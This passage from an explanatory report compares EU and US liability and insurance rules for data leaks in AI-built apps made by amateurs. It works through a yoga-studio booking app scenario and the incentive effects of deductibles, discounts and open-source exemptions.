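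Small sellers must still meet the security requirements, but authorities must consider a company's size when setting a fine and cannot fine very small firms for missing the 24-hour deadline. Slides from the European Commission (2025) put mobile apps in the category where manufacturers assess their own products. Self-assessment keeps costs down, but a seller who doesn't know what access control is could approve an unsafe app in good faith.

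The two laws also reinforce each other. If a manufacturer breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, a court will presume the product was defective. A downloadable app that ignored the Act's requirements would be easier to challenge.

A pending EU reform seems unlikely to change this much. The April version of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists in its title the laws the reform would amend. The list includes neither of these two, but it does include the EU's data protection law, which is more important for leaks. The reform was still a proposal on 21 October, when the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position.

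### A leaking booking app in the EU

Suppose the yoga teacher turns her AI-built booking site into a web application and rents it to 20 studios for €30 a month each. She stores their data with the app builder. An attacker changes the booking numbers in the address bar and copies the names, email addresses and injury notes of one studio's 300 students.

| Who claims | From whom | For what | Main obstacle |
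|---|---|---|---|
| Students | The studio | Financial loss or distress, under data protection law | Each student has to prove harm |
| Students | The teacher, and possibly the app builder | The same | A company that only handles data for the studio is liable only if it broke its own duties |
| A student who suffers physical injury or loses private data for good | The teacher, and possibly the app builder | The injury or lost data, under the Product Liability Directive | The leak alone is not enough |
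| The studio | The teacher | Refunds and the cost of dealing with the leak, under their contract | Limits in the contract, and her ability to pay |
| The teacher | The app builder | A share of what she has paid | The builder's terms of service |

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the students their best claim. The studio is responsible because it decided to collect the data, and the teacher has her own duty to keep the data secure because she stores it for the studio. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that fear of misuse can count as harm, and that the organisation responsible for the data must prove its security was appropriate.

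Awards to each person may be small. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be suitable for each person who had lost control of data scraped from Facebook. At that rate, the 300 students would receive €30,000 in total, more than four years of the teacher's revenue from the app. Health details might justify more. But many students would not bother to claim €100, and if only 15 did, the total would be €1,500. Group claims could bring the total closer to €30,000.

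A student could claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive if the attacker had permanently erased her private training diary, or if a violent former partner had used a leaked class time to find and injure her. She could not claim just because a stranger had read her injury notes. The studio could not claim for its lost booking records, because the Directive does not cover professional data.

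The Cyber Resilience Act would not apply to the browser version. If the teacher also offered a phone app, the Act would cover the app and the database it needs to work. Once she learned of the attack, she would have 24 hours to send a warning.

### The same leak in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of either EU law and relies more on contracts, negligence claims and government enforcement. Software contracts commonly provide a product "as is" and limit compensation to the fees paid. If the studio had paid the teacher $360 and spent $10,000 on the leak, such a contract could limit its claim to $360. The teacher would face the same kind of limit if she tried to recover money from the app builder.

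The students never agreed to the contract between the studio and the teacher, so its limit on liability would not normally bind them. To win a negligence claim, they would have to show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused a loss that the law recognises. Courts generally don't lower the standard of care for beginners, such as learner drivers, but they may expect more of a freelancer who claims special expertise.

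The type of loss is often the harder problem. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, though Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed one in 2018, when employees of the hospital group UPMC sued over stolen personal data. In federal court, the students would also have to show concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals, but the U.S. Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses claim damages for the false alerts. A student whose data was stolen but not yet misused might therefore have difficulty suing, depending on the court.

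Some state laws reduce this problem. California lets consumers claim roughly $100 to $800 each after certain breaches without proving a financial loss. But they can claim only from businesses above size thresholds that a yoga studio would rarely reach.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including poor security and false claims about it. In 2025, it ordered the web hosting company GoDaddy to set up a security programme with independent assessments, after accusing it of misleading customers about its protections. This is a precedent for action against app builders, because GoDaddy also hosts websites for many small businesses. The order included no fine. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of this law, but breaking an FTC order can cost more than $50,000 per violation.

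American law therefore seems more likely than EU law to leave the students to bear the loss. The FTC might act against a large toolmaker, but a freelancer is more likely to be sued by a client. An amateur may be too small or too poor to be worth pursuing.

### What insurers ask and exclude

A cyber insurance policy usually covers the policyholder's own costs after an attack, such as investigators and notices to customers, and claims from people whose data leaked. If a studio sued the teacher over a defect in her app, she would more often need professional or technology liability insurance. The general liability policy that many small businesses buy usually excludes data leaks.

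Insurers have begun to mention AI in these policies, but their approaches differ. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional liability and some other policies, which applies to claims arising from almost any use of AI. By contrast, the cyber insurer Coalition has offered wording since 2024 that explicitly covers security failures caused by AI.

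A broad exclusion could leave a freelancer without cover because an AI tool wrote the code, even if a specialist had reviewed every line. That might discourage AI use, but it would not reward careful use. None of these three forms sets a price for AI-written code or distinguishes reviewed code from unread code.

Applications for cyber insurance commonly ask about backups, software updates and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy because the electronics manufacturer International Control Services had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two agreed to cancel it. But an insurer learns little from these questions about whether an app lets one student open another's booking. It is unclear how many insurers now ask who reviews AI-written code, and a novice might not be able to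 answer accurately.

The evidence on prices is older. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Many insurers charged flat rates. Others adjusted the price for the customer's revenue or industry, and only the more sophisticated ones also considered specific security practices. If small builders still pay flat rates, a careful builder would pay the same as a careless one of the same size.

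### When insurance rewards care

Suppose a builder would have to pay the full $500,000 cost of a breach, and a $4,000 review would cut the chance of a breach from 5% to 2.5%. Without insurance, the review saves the builder $12,500 on average, so the builder should buy it. If a policy covers the entire loss and the premium is the same with or without the review, the builder saves $4,000 by skipping the review. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that people take less care when someone else pays for the consequences.

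A deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays, restores some of the incentive. With a $50,000 deductible, the review saves the builder $1,250 on average (2.5% of $50,000), which is still less than the review costs. The deductible would have to reach $160,000 before the review paid for itself, and few small builders could afford that after a breach.

A discount works better. With the $50,000 deductible, the insurer would have to take at least $2,750 off the premium. The review saves the insurer $11,250 on average, so the insurer could afford the discount and still have money to check that the review took place.

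This may not work for very small sites. If the teacher's expected loss were $500 a year, halving it would save $250, which would pay for very little expert time. An app builder could instead buy a single policy for all the sites it hosts. The insurer could inspect one set of defaults and one automated review, and price the policy by how well they protect thousands of sites. The app builder would also have a reason to fix flaws its customers don't understand.

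Insurance can also compensate victims when the builder cannot. The hobbyist with $2,000 in savings could not pay a $30,000 award, so liability alone would do little for her victims. This is a good reason to require insurance for higher-risk apps, though victims could still go unpaid if the insurer cancels a policy over an inaccurate answer.

### Would liability deter amateurs and open-source developers?

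Critics of software liability worry that one mistake could ruin an amateur. The concern is reasonable, especially since the Product Liability Directive does not let countries cap compensation. Precautions also cost small sellers more per customer. A $4,000 review costs the teacher $200 for each of her 20 studios, but would cost a company with 20,000 customers only 20 cents per customer. If toolmakers were liable too, they might raise prices or turn beginners away.

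Some deterrence from liability is desirable. If an app brings its owner and users $6,000 of benefit but causes $25,000 of expected harm to others, people overall are better off if nobody publishes it until it is safer. But an amateur may not know whether her app is harmful, and may give up a harmless one out of fear. Making the toolmaker share liability could reduce this problem, except for flaws that depend on facts only the user knows.

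Liability might lead volunteers to stop publishing open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. Some volunteers, like curl's maintainers, are already overstretched. Both EU laws address this concern by excluding open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a free component into a paid product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the component's defects.

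The Cyber Resilience Act places no duties on people who contribute code to a project they don't control. Foundations and companies that provide sustained support for open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties, and authorities cannot fine them. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidance says that a donation link alone does not make a project commercial, even if donations exceed its costs.

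These exclusions answer much of the objection, but amateurs can find it hard to tell whether they qualify. A free app can still be commercial if it requires people's data for advertising, or if a "donation" is in practice the price of using it. The exclusions also leave some victims without a claim under the directive, even though a flaw in a hobbyist's free app can do the same damage as one in a paid app. The directive lets countries set up compensation schemes for cases where nobody liable can pay, but does not require them to. The directive is only now taking effect, so there is no evidence yet on how many amateurs it will deter.
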